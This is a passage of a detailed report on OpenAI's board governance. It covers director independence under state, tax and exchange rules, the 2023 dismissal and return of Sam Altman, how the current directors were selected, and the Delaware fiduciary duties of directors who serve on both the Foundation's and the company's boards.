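The foundation-only directors also have connections to OpenAI. In 2024 the Foundation gave Carnegie Mellon University, Kolter's employer, $950,000 for research on controlling highly capable AI. The Foundation's tax return doesn't show which researchers received the money, or whether the university received it before Kolter joined the board that August. Kolter also co-founded Gray Swan AI, a security start-up that has run public contests to break the safeguards of leading models, including OpenAI's. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, long enough ago to meet the three-year limit that both exchanges apply to former employees.

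The next table applies the tests to each director. It omits Delaware's test because the result depends on the decision at issue. "Probably" and "doubtful" are inferences from the rules and the known ties, since OpenAI has published no findings on individual directors.

| Director | Tie to OpenAI or its industry | California, paragraph 15 | Tax test | Stock exchange rules | Serves only the Foundation |
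|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Chief executive | No | No | No | No |
| Taylor | Sierra builds on its models | Board decides | Yes, in 2024 | Depends on Sierra's payments | No |
| D'Angelo | Quora resells access to its models | Board decides | Yes, in 2024 | Depends on Quora's payments | No |
| Desmond-Hellmann | None known | Board decides | Yes, in 2024 | Probably | No |
| Seligman | None known | Board decides | Yes, in 2024 | Probably | No |
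| Nakasone | None known | Board decides | Yes, in 2024 | Probably | No |
| Ogunlesi | Invests in AI data centres | Board decides | Probably | Probably | No |
| Vélez | Nubank is a customer | Board decides | Doubtful | Probably | No |
| Vince | BNY is a customer | Board decides | Probably | Probably | No |
| Kolter | University grant in 2024; security start-up | Not covered | Yes, in 2024 | Not covered | Yes |
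| Christiano | Employee until 2021 | Not covered | Probably | Not covered | Yes |

### How a stock exchange would judge the same ties

The exchanges set different limits, and for some directors the choice of exchange could decide whether they count as independent. The New York Stock Exchange excludes a director who works for a company that did too much business with the listed company in any of the past three years. The limit is the greater of $1 million and 2 percent of the other company's revenue. Nasdaq's limit is the greater of $200,000 and 5 percent of the revenue of whichever company received the money.

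Suppose that Sierra had revenue of $100 million and spent $3 million a year on OpenAI's models. The New York limit would be $2 million, so Taylor would not qualify as independent. Nasdaq bases its limit on the revenue of the company receiving the money, which here is OpenAI. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, a news report in Ukrainian, gives OpenAI's revenue as $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would put the Nasdaq limit at $2 billion, and Taylor would easily qualify. The New York rule is stricter for directors whose own companies are small, so it restricts a start-up founder more than a banker. BNY's revenue was about $18.6 billion in 2024, so under that rule it could have paid OpenAI roughly $370 million that year without affecting Vince's independence.

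OpenAI might not have to meet the exchanges' requirement for an independent majority. Both exchanges exempt a company if one holder has more than half the voting power to elect directors, and the Foundation alone appoints the company's board. If OpenAI claimed that exemption, paragraph 15 would be the main rule requiring an independent majority, and it would matter more after a listing than before.

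The exemption does not cover the audit committee. Federal rules bar its members from taking consulting or advisory fees from the company, but they expressly allow members to sit on an affiliate's board, so serving on both boards would not keep a director off the committee.

A listing would also affect Delaware's test. Since March 2025 the state's corporation statute has defined a disinterested director as someone who is not a party to a transaction, has no material interest in it and has no material relationship with anyone who does. The test applies to each transaction separately, so D'Angelo might have a personal stake in the prices OpenAI charges resellers but none in an office lease. At listed companies the statute presumes that directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under the exchange's rules, and a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts"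 to overcome that presumption. After a listing, a board finding that Taylor or Vince is independent would therefore make some later decisions harder to challenge in court.

### Whether the ties matter

Objections to the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's often appear alongside objections to directors' outside business, but the overlap objection would stand even if no director had any. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, told Route Fifty (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025) that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people serve on both boards. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, the Foundation's governance structure has alarmed nonprofit leaders and watchdogs more than anything else about it.

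The other objection is that most of the directors have ties to OpenAI's business, and the count is accurate. Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince have such ties, and they are six of the company's nine voting directors and six of the eleven directors on the Foundation's board. Counting Kolter, because of his start-up and the grant to his university, would raise the Foundation's figure to seven.

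The reply is that people with the experience to oversee a company of this size nearly always have outside interests. OpenAI sells so widely, with about 100 million paying users for ChatGPT alone, that barring customers from the board would rule out most heads of large businesses. A customer also has some independence from OpenAI, because it is the one paying and can buy elsewhere. Vince would be unlikely to risk his position at BNY to protect a software contract. A board without such people might be less able to question management on finance, security or contracts, which would not help the charity.

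This is a good answer for an ordinary company, where the main worry is that directors will be too friendly to management. It is less convincing here because the same directors also serve a charity whose mission may require the company to grow more slowly. The charity's concern is whether a director's other interests give them a reason to prefer faster growth.

The ties differ greatly on that measure. Ogunlesi's is the strongest, because investors in data centres gain when AI developers expand. It is also the tie that the formal tests are least likely to catch. Taylor and D'Angelo benefit from better and cheaper models, though they might also want OpenAI to leave room for smaller companies. Vélez and Vince have a weaker interest in the pace of releases, because their banks can function without the newest model. It is unknown whether any of these interests has influenced a vote.

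The count also shows that OpenAI can easily meet paragraph 15, which requires five independent directors out of nine. Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Nakasone make three, so the board has to accept only two of the other five outsiders as independent, and it could choose the two bankers. OpenAI therefore probably complies even if its board takes a fairly strict view of the others. It could show this by naming the five or more directors it relies on and stating the standard it used, as it would have to do each year after a listing. Not For Private Gain asked for this information to be included in the company's first annual report on its progress towards the mission, a report the restructuring agreements require.

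### The company's three committees

Paragraph 16 requires the company's board to have three committees of independent directors: Audit and Risk, Compensation, and Nominating and Governance. They would oversee the accounts, executive pay and the choice of board candidates, the areas where managers who picked their own supervisors could do the most harm.

The public record doesn't make clear whether all three committees are operating. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose who sits on them. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether Taylor, for example, helps set Altman's pay, or whether a director who runs one of OpenAI's customers sits on Audit and Risk.

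The older committees of the nonprofit's board are better documented. According to the 2024 return, the Audit Committee consisted solely of independent directors, and it reviewed and approved the return before the rest of the board received it. An outside accountant compiled or reviewed the charity's accounts for the year but did not audit them. A compensation committee set Altman's pay in an earlier year. The board had therefore used audit and compensation committees before the recapitalization, but they belonged to the charity, so they don't prove that the company has met paragraph 16.

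The members of the three committees must come from the eight outside directors who vote at the company, because Altman cannot serve and Kolter and Christiano are not company directors. If the board decided that the five with business ties were not independent, the other three would have to fill every seat. When the Nominating and Governance Committee recommends a candidate for the company's board, its members can vote on that candidate again as directors of the Foundation, which makes the appointment.

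## How much say does the chief executive have over the people who oversee him?

Sam Altman has one vote of eleven on the Foundation's board, which chooses the company's directors, and one of nine on the company's board, which oversees him as chief executive. No known rule lets him appoint or remove a director alone. His best-documented influence over the board dates from November 2023, when he proposed the three people who then took over. He had no seat at the time and was negotiating his return after the board dismissed him. His part in choosing directors since then mostly has to be inferred, because OpenAI doesn't publish its boards' votes and rarely explains who proposed a candidate.

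### The dismissal

In November 2023, the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked for OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. The board had once had eight members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, and its 2016 bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove members, which took only four votes on a board of six.

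On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders used those votes to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Altman and Brockman from the board. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman, the chair, wrote afterwards that he hadn't known about the meeting, although a chair normally decides when a board meets. He resigned from OpenAI the same day.

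The directors gave no details at the time. Toner has since described their reasons several times, most formally in recorded testimony for *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reported her saying that Sutskever had started the process by confiding his concerns, and that the directors saw a pattern in Altman's behaviour involving his honesty and his "resistance of board oversight". Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported her testimony that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, supported this account, though Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him.

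Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had lied to other directors in an attempt to push her off the board after she published a research paper (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). If that is true, the chief executive was trying to remove one of his overseers weeks before they removed him. The public evidence for this allegation is mainly her word. At the trial, Altman rejected the general charge of dishonesty and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

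### How Altman came back

The four directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make the staff or Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, accept the decision. Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that a lawyer for OpenAI had warned her that the dismissal might destroy the company, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned at once (summarised in Fortune, 2023). The legal claim was doubtful, since she owed her duties to the nonprofit's mission, not to the survival of its business.

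Altman's texts with Mira Murati, the technology chief and interim chief executive, on 19 November show his own part in the pressure. They became a trial exhibit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces them. In the morning Altman wrote that D'Angelo wanted until the end of the day to find an arrangement the board could accept, and that he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had refused. In the evening Murati told him the directors were convinced of their decision and wanted someone else in the job that night. Altman asked whether Microsoft buying OpenAI would give the board the governance it wanted. Shortly before midnight he suggested that staff "get a petition of everyone saying they will quit and join". By then he was planning a new venture in case he failed to regain the company.

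About 90 percent of employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The texts prove that Altman encouraged this threat, but not that he invented it, since he had already asked Murati that evening whether the team should send its letter to the board. They also don't explain why so many people signed. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers told California's attorney general there was "zero support" for the idea that employees had acted only for money. A former employee who had signed told the newsletter Obsolete that this was a lie. The company had been in the middle of a tender offer, in which staff could sell shares, and people had millions of dollars at stake. The former employee added that many colleagues didn't trust Altman but thought the company would die if they didn't sign.

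Murati's testimony fits that second explanation. She said Altman was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive, but she wanted him to stay as chief executive because she feared OpenAI would fall apart (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Employees could therefore back his return without thinking the directors were wrong about him.

### Who chose the new board

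On 21 November, four days after the dismissal, the parties agreed that Altman would return as chief executive without a seat on the board. The board would consist of Bret Taylor as chair, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats.

According to GeekWire, a group text from that day, unredacted for the trial, shows that Altman asked Microsoft executives for their views on possible directors and by evening proposed exactly this board. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was risky because he was too "mercurial". Altman replied that, after talking to Summers, he would accept him because he wanted to save the company, and asked whether the others could "live with it". Nadella asked to call Summers that night.

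Altman didn't get everything he wanted. He called the compromise "bullshit", he lost his own seat, and D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him. He also had no vote on the appointments, because only the four directors who had dismissed him could still elect directors. But they chose under threat of losing the entire staff, from a narrow set of options that Altman had helped to define and had cleared with the largest investor.

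Microsoft also had real but limited influence. Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to Diane Greene, formerly of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a long-serving Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who became a director four months later. But GeekWire names thirteen outsiders whom the participants discussed, besides the three on Altman's list, and only she ever joined. Summers joined despite Smith's doubts. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of them had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

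Microsoft never had a voting seat on the nonprofit's board. After the crisis it gained a non-voting observer. According to OpenAI's letter to California, the observer sat out any part of a meeting that could create a conflict. Microsoft gave up the observer role in July 2024.

### The review and Altman's return to the board

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. Taylor and Summers, both from the list Altman had proposed, oversaw the investigation. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. The firm concluded that the previous board had acted within its discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, finances or statements to investors.

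This partly supports each side. Toner had said much the same in December 2023, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the cause was a lack of trust, not AI safety. But directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety either, so the distinction is less reassuring than it sounds. The report is private, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the allegation that the chief executive had tried to remove a director.

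OpenAI announced on 8 March 2024 that Altman would rejoin the board and that Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo would join it. Only Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo were directors before that day, so Altman couldn't have voted on his own return, and he could have voted on the other three appointments only if the board had seated him first. OpenAI's 2025 letter states that Altman "was reinstated as CEO and a director" after a wave of support, without mentioning that he rejoined the board months after he returned as CEO.

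### How directors have joined since

Altman has had a vote on the nonprofit's board ever since, and the directors elect their own successors. The table lists what is publicly documented about each director's selection separately from whether Altman was in a position to vote on it. It includes Summers and Simo, who have left.

| Director | Chosen | Documented origin of the choice | Altman had a vote? |
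|---|---|---|---|
| D'Angelo | 2018; kept in November 2023 | On Altman's proposed list in 2023 | In 2018 only |
| Taylor | November 2023 | On Altman's proposed list | No |
| Summers | November 2023 | On Altman's proposed list, over a Microsoft objection | No |
| Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Nadella suggested her in November 2023 | No |
| Seligman, Simo | March 2024 | None known | No |
| Nakasone, Kolter | June and August 2024 | None known | Yes |
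| Ogunlesi | January 2025 | None known | Yes |
| Vélez, Vince | July 2026 | None known | Yes |
| Christiano | September 2026 | The states required another foundation-only director | Yes |

Seven of the ten other directors now on the Foundation's board joined while Altman had a vote. How he used it is unknown. He may have abstained, or joined a unanimous decision to appoint someone another director had found. Chief executives of ordinary companies often recruit directors informally, and no public information rules out that Altman did the same.

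Critics tend to treat Altman's influence over the board as settled. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) argued that a repeat of his 2023 dismissal was possible in theory but extremely unlikely, because the nonprofit's board was "much more tightly under his control". The former employee quoted by Obsolete went further and called the board "packed with a supermajority of Sam loyalists". Neither cited a vote or a document as evidence. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, a Bloomberg opinion column, Olson (2026) also saw little chance of another dismissal, but because she thought the new directors were pressing the company harder for investor returns. Directors with that priority would not necessarily be loyal to Altman, and might replace him if he stopped delivering.

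Departures from the board are also ambiguous evidence of the chief executive's influence. A takeover offer from investors led by Musk, which Toberoff (2025) sent to OpenAI's directors on 10 February 2025, lists all ten people then on the board. Eight of them are still there. Simo left to work under Altman, and Summers resigned after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. No director is known to have left since March 2024 over a disagreement with the chief executive. This could mean the directors are reluctant to confront him, or that they settle their differences privately.

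Investors have had more visible influence on OpenAI's structure than on its choice of directors. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless the company converted to a conventional for-profit, and investors might then have gained board seats. Under the final terms they gained none, because the Foundation appoints the whole board. No evidence has emerged that an investor or customer demanded the appointment of Ogunlesi, Vélez or Vince, despite their business ties.

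### Altman's positions now

As a Foundation director, Altman can vote on every appointment to the company's board. He cannot join the company's Nominating and Governance Committee, which is reserved for independent directors, but he is one of eleven people who can vote on its recommendations when they go to the Foundation for approval.

Altman no longer sits on the Safety and Security Committee. He was one of four directors on it when the nonprofit created it in May 2024, alongside Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman. The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices, and its recommendations included independent governance. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an oversight committee of the board under Zico Kolter, and Altman left. OpenAI wrote in its tax return for that year that it had formed an "independent" committee in May, but that description is accurate only for the period after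 Altman left.

The same return shows that Altman was an officer of the charity as well as a director. He signed it on 17 November 2025 as "Dir/Pres/CEO", and the form names him as the charity's principal officer. The return covers 2024, but the tax rules require the signer to be an officer at the time of filing. Altman was therefore the Foundation's president and chief executive three weeks after the recapitalization, while also running the company it was supposed to oversee.

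This was easier to justify when the nonprofit was a small entity at the top of one organisation, with one employee in 2024, than it is now that the nonprofit is one of the richest charities in the world. The nonprofit had still not found an executive director when Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026, and it appears not to have appointed one by December. The group's finding and the tax return could both be correct if Altman gave up the title after signing, or if he keeps it without running the charity day to day. OpenAI has not publicly explained which is the case.

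The vacant executive director post affects oversight because part-time directors depend on staff to prepare information and questions for them. An executive director who worked only for the Foundation could ask the company for documents, commission outside advice and speak to the directors without Altman's involvement. Without one, the company's own managers are best placed to brief the board on the company. Filling the post will not guarantee separation, however, since the dual directors, including Altman, can vote on whom to hire. An executive director who reported to Altman as president would add very little separation.

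### Who could dismiss him

Delaware law lets a corporation's board remove its officers unless the bylaws set another procedure, according to a JD Supra article on Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal. Since October 2025, OpenAI's company bylaws have required a two-thirds vote of the non-employee directors to remove the chief executive. Before that, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The newsletter Shopifreaks reported this change, citing a court filing by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was Musk's expert witness.

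The newsletter is wrong that Altman would need only two directors besides himself to keep his job. In May 2026 the company had six outside directors with votes, and two-thirds of six is four, so two supporters could not have saved him. The newsletter's figure is correct only if Altman's own vote counts, but the rule counts only non-employees' votes. Vélez and Vince have since joined, bringing the number of outside directors to eight, and dismissing Altman would now take six of their votes whether or not his own counts.

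The Foundation's other route is to use its power over the company's board to replace directors who refuse to dismiss Altman. The table compares both routes with the rule in 2023, assuming that everyone entitled to vote does so and that the Foundation decides by simple majority.

| Route | Who votes | Votes needed | Supporters Altman needs besides himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit board, November 2023 | 6 directors | 4 | 2 |
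| Company board, now | 8 outside directors | 6 | 3 |
| Foundation replaces company directors, now | 11 directors | 6 | 5 |

Suppose four of the company's outside directors wanted to remove Altman and four did not. The company's vote would fail, because removal needs two-thirds of them. But if Kolter and Christiano sided with the four who wanted him out, those six would be a majority at the Foundation whether Altman voted (six of eleven) or not (six of ten). They could then remove two of the directors who opposed removal from the company's board. Four of the remaining six outside directors would favour removing Altman, which is enough to remove him.

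The two-thirds rule is therefore a smaller obstacle than it appears, provided the Foundation's directors are willing to use their power to change the company's board. Its more lasting effect is that Kolter and Christiano, who have no vote at the company, can no longer vote directly on dismissing the chief executive, as they could under the old rule. They can only join an effort to change the company's board, which is slower and more public.

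The supermajority rule would not have prevented Altman's firing in 2023, since all three non-employee directors voted against him. Supporters of such rules argue that a handful of people should not be able to throw a company of this size into crisis in an afternoon, while critics say the rules entrench managers. The newsletter cites a 2024 finding by the proxy adviser ISS that just over a third of S&P 500 companies use supermajority rules, but the comparison is weak because those rules mostly govern shareholder votes rather than board votes.

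Six Foundation directors, or two-thirds of shareholders, could remove a company director who voted to dismiss Altman. A Foundation director is safer from investors, because only the other Foundation directors can choose who serves on that board. The 2016 bylaws let a majority of the board remove a member. If that rule is still in force, Altman would need the votes of five other directors to remove one who had opposed him.

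In 2023 three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman gave up their seats to end the crisis, without anyone using a power to remove them. Any director considering the same vote today would have to expect similar pressure, from a much larger staff and from investors with far more money at risk. Yet investors may not always take Altman's side. Mint's *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line* reported in spring 2026 that some shareholders had privately questioned whether he should lead OpenAI through a stock market listing and suggested Taylor as his successor. Taylor responded by calling Altman "uniquely qualified". As chair of both boards, Taylor would be central to any dismissal and might also benefit from it.

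Outsiders have no vote, and the one serious attempt to remove Altman through the courts failed. Musk asked for an order removing Altman as chief executive and director (Bloomberg, *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms*, 2026), but a jury rejected his lawsuit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

### Should he sit on the Foundation's board?

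Almost every large American company gives its chief executive a seat on its board, because no one else there knows the business as well. The same reasoning applies to a charity whose main asset is one company. The Foundation's directors have to judge whether the company is serving its mission, and they can question Altman directly. He has only one of eleven votes, and OpenAI's letter to California stressed that most of the directors are independent. He also has less formal power than many founders, and he owns no shares in OpenAI directly. At Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, the founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters when it went public in November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

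But the Foundation is the company's controlling shareholder as well as a charity, and its most important task is to choose the people who supervise Altman. Even if he never votes, his presence can discourage other directors from raising doubts about him or discussing a successor. They could meet without him, as the directors did in 2023, but the meeting itself would be a sign of trouble. Anthropic shows that a different arrangement is workable, since an independent trust there can appoint most of the directors.

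OpenAI's history also weakens the argument that giving Altman a board seat keeps the other directors informed. He was a director when the board, by Toner's account, found out about ChatGPT from social media. His supporters can answer that the board is now larger and more experienced, and has added a whistleblower hotline and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, but those changes would work just as well if he had no vote.

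Toner puts less weight on Altman's character than on the structure around him. In November 2026 she told The Verge's *Decoder* podcast that she would of course vote to dismiss him again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). Asked whether he was trustworthy, she said we would be in a bad position if our hopes for the future depended on one person being trustworthy, and argued for bringing more people and perspectives into the decisions.

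The Foundation could keep Altman's knowledge without giving him a vote on his overseers by making him an observer, the role Kolter already has at the company. Altman would attend the Foundation's meetings, answer questions and leave when the directors discussed him or the company's board. He would give up little formal power, since his single vote would seldom decide anything. The directors could discuss his performance routinely, before a disagreement became a crisis. Neither attorney general required this change, but the Foundation's board could adopt it at any time.

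## Can the same people approve a decision for the company and judge it for the charity?

Delaware law allows the same person to sit on the boards of a parent and its subsidiary, so OpenAI's nine dual directors may vote for a decision at the company and then vote on it again at the Foundation. Holding both posts doesn't reduce their duties to either body, and where the two bodies' interests differ, a court can make the directors prove that the outcome was fair. These duties are harder to enforce for the charity, because in practice only the attorneys general can take the directors to court on its behalf, while the company's investors can sue fairly easily.

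### What a dual director owes each body

Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains that a director's duty of loyalty is to act in good faith and in the reasonable belief that the action is best for the corporation. A director who sits on both boards owes this duty to two corporations with different purposes.

Paragraph 5 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the Foundation's directors to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", and they have no shareholders to consider. The company's directors must balance three interests, which OpenAI listed in its 2025 letter to California: the public benefit (here, the mission), the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the interests of shareholders. The Delaware statute that requires this balancing doesn't rank the three.

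Under paragraph 8, the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, rather than balancing it against other interests. The same rule applies to members of the Safety and Security Committee when they act for the committee. The rule is in the company's charter because Delaware lets a charter change how a board uses its powers. An investor who loses money because the board delays an unsafe model therefore has little ground for complaint.

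Much depends on which decisions count as safety and security, and OpenAI hasn't published its definition. Suppose the company must choose between using computing capacity for safety tests and using it to serve paying customers. The company's board may consider only the mission if it treats this as a safety question, but it may also weigh the lost revenue if it treats this as a budget question. A Foundation director who thought the board had chosen the wrong category would have to persuade colleagues who had helped choose it. Not For Private Gain also criticized the rule for not explicitly covering other areas where commercial interests might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying.

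Even a director who considers only the mission can favour the company. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that both attorneys general required the company to follow, includes the view that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. A director can therefore believe that a fast release serves the charity, and will probably find this easier to believe after supporting it at the company.

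### How one duty became two

Before the recapitalization, this problem hardly existed in law. The nonprofit's board managed the business under a single duty. The old for-profit arm's operating agreement, which every investor had to accept, put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

In May 2025, after OpenAI announced that the business would become a PBC, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned the attorneys general that the new company's directors would have different duties even if the charity elected them. Firing a director who put profit first might achieve little, because the replacement would face the same circumstances and might have to make the same choice. The group wanted the company's charter to put the mission first in everything, but the states obtained this only for safety and security. On prices, fundraising, acquisitions and most contracts, the company's directors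 still have to balance the mission against other interests, including those of shareholders, so the warning still applies.

### What the Delaware courts have decided

The leading case on people who serve on two boards is *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc.*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1983. The Signal Companies owned 50.5 percent of UOP, an industrial company, and wanted the rest. Two Signal officers who were directors of both companies, Charles Arledge and Andrew Chitiea, concluded in a study that the remaining shares would be a good investment at any price up to $24 a share. Signal paid $21. UOP's other directors and its minority shareholders approved the merger without seeing the study. Paying $24 would have given the minority shareholders about $17 million more and cut Signal's expected return only from 15.7 to 15.5 percent.

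The court reversed a judgment in Signal's favour. It held that Delaware has no "safe harbor" for divided loyalties, and that a director of both a parent and its subsidiary owes the same duty of good management to each. Dual directors must do what is best for both companies unless an independent group negotiates for the other side or they stay out of the matter completely. Signal's people had abstained from UOP's formal vote, but this didn't protect them because they had taken part in other ways and the study had stayed secret.

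A similar problem would arise at OpenAI if the company offered to buy back some of the Foundation's shares. The dual directors might have learned at a company board meeting that new investors were about to pay a much higher price. As Foundation directors they should use that knowledge to refuse the offer, but as company directors they should want to buy cheaply. The safest course under *Weinberger* would be for Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the foundation-only directors, to negotiate for the Foundation with their own lawyers and bankers.

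Serving on two boards isn't a breach in itself. In *Trados* (2013), a lower Delaware court explained that someone with duties to two parties has a conflict only when the parties' interests diverge. The behaviour of the other directors also matters. In its 1989 ruling on the auction of the publisher Macmillan, reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare, Delaware's Supreme Court applied its strict fairness test because some directors had divided loyalties and the "allegedly independent directors" had provided no serious oversight. If a dispute at OpenAI reached court, Kolter's and Christiano's questions and objections could affect how closely a judge examined everyone else's votes.

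In *Weinberger*, the court protected a subsidiary's minority shareholders from its parent. OpenAI's critics fear the opposite, that directors will favour the subsidiary at the parent's expense. Directors who sit on both boards owe duties to both organisations, but the best-known precedents come from lawsuits by investors who felt cheated by a parent, so they are a weaker guide to what a charity can demand from a company it controls.

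The Foundation also can't expect special loyalty from the company's directors just because it appointed them. *Directors Designated By Investors Owe Fiduciary Duties to the Company*, an article by the law firm Morris James, quotes a 1987 Delaware ruling that directors owe no special duty to the class of shareholders that elected them. The article gives the example of Air Products, which tried to take over its rival Airgas and got its own nominees onto the Airgas board. Those nominees decided that the Air Products offer was too low and voted with their colleagues to keep the defence that blocked it. Outsiders appointed by the Foundation to the company's board would be just as free to disagree with the Foundation on commercial matters.

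### Why the rule for wholly owned subsidiaries doesn't fit

In *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders, since nobody else owns part of it. If the Foundation owned the whole company, directors who sit on both boards could put the charity first in every decision without wronging anyone.

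The Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company, and other investors own the rest. The company's directors owe duties to the corporation, even though the Foundation has the right to appoint all of them. The Foundation probably has a duty of its own, because Delaware treats a shareholder with that much power over a board as a controlling shareholder, which must be fair to the other shareholders when it makes its own deals with the company.

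### What a charity's directors must protect

The duties of the Foundation's directors come partly from *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision. The F. M. Kirby Foundation, a charitable corporation, had made a deal with members of the Kirby family over its stock in Alleghany, a company the family controlled. The court held that corporate law governs the directors of a charitable corporation. Trust law would have been stricter, because it lets a court undo a trustee's deal with the trust even if the price was fair. Under corporate law, a deal between a charity and its directors can stand if a neutral body approves it or the directors show that it was fair.

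This helps OpenAI's dual directors because a conflict alone doesn't make a transaction invalid. The court also said that judges should not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's properly made decisions, so an attorney general would need more than a disagreement about strategy to challenge one.

But *Oberly* also held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. In 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* used this reasoning against OpenAI's original plan, arguing that removing the nonprofit's control would pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to its charitable purpose. The same argument would apply if the Foundation's directors later gave up that control.

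### Who can sue

| Who | Whom they can sue | For what | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company shareholders | The company's directors | Disloyal or unfair dealing | They usually have to sue on the company's behalf |
| Holders of at least 2 percent of the company's shares | The company's directors | Failing to balance the mission with other interests | After a listing, shares worth $2 million are enough |
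| The Foundation | The company's directors | Either of the above | Its own board, mostly dual directors, decides whether to sue |
| The two attorneys general | The Foundation's directors | Disloyalty to the mission, or misuse of charitable assets | They have no direct authority over the company's business decisions |
| Members of the public | Nobody | Not applicable | The attorneys general represent them |

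American courts readily let shareholders sue on a corporation's behalf when the people in control refuse to, as Open Casebook's *The Basics* explains. The special suit to enforce a public benefit corporation's public purpose is much less tested. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain found no reported case of anyone bringing one in the more than ten years since Delaware created this type of company.

The charity has no shareholders because OpenAI's founding certificate of 2015 set it up as a non-stock corporation. Its only legal members are its own directors. Kolter or Christiano might be able to sue in the Foundation's name as members, but either would find it hard to run a lawsuit against nine colleagues. The Delaware Department of Justice describes its attorney general as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She and her California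 counterpart have many other cases and limited information about what happens in the boardroom.

The dual directors therefore face uneven legal pressure. Microsoft or any other large investor could sue them over an expensive commercial concession to the mission. If they instead favored investors at the charity's expense, they would have to worry mainly about two state officials, who might never learn of it. Delaware law reduces this imbalance by protecting PBC directors who balance the competing interests in an informed and disinterested way, but an investor would be quick to dispute that a dual director is disinterested.

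### Decisions where the two bodies' interests part

The company needs capital, and raising it usually means issuing shares. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and the Foundation still holds 26 percent, worth $260 billion. If new investors put in $100 billion at a fair price, the Foundation's stake falls to 23.6 percent but is still worth $260 billion. If they put in the same amount at a 20 percent discount, the stake falls to about 23.1 percent and $254 billion. The company's board might accept a discount like that to get the money quickly or win an important partner. The Foundation would lose nearly $6 billion, and it could keep its percentage only by buying shares, although nearly all its wealth is already in the company.

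Paragraph 7 gives the Foundation a veto over a sale like this only if the new shares can vote in director elections. According to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post on an incorporation service's website, the company's charter authorises about 17.9 billion common and 5.5 billion preferred shares. OpenAI hasn't said how many of these it has issued, so outsiders can't tell how many more it could sell without amending the charter.

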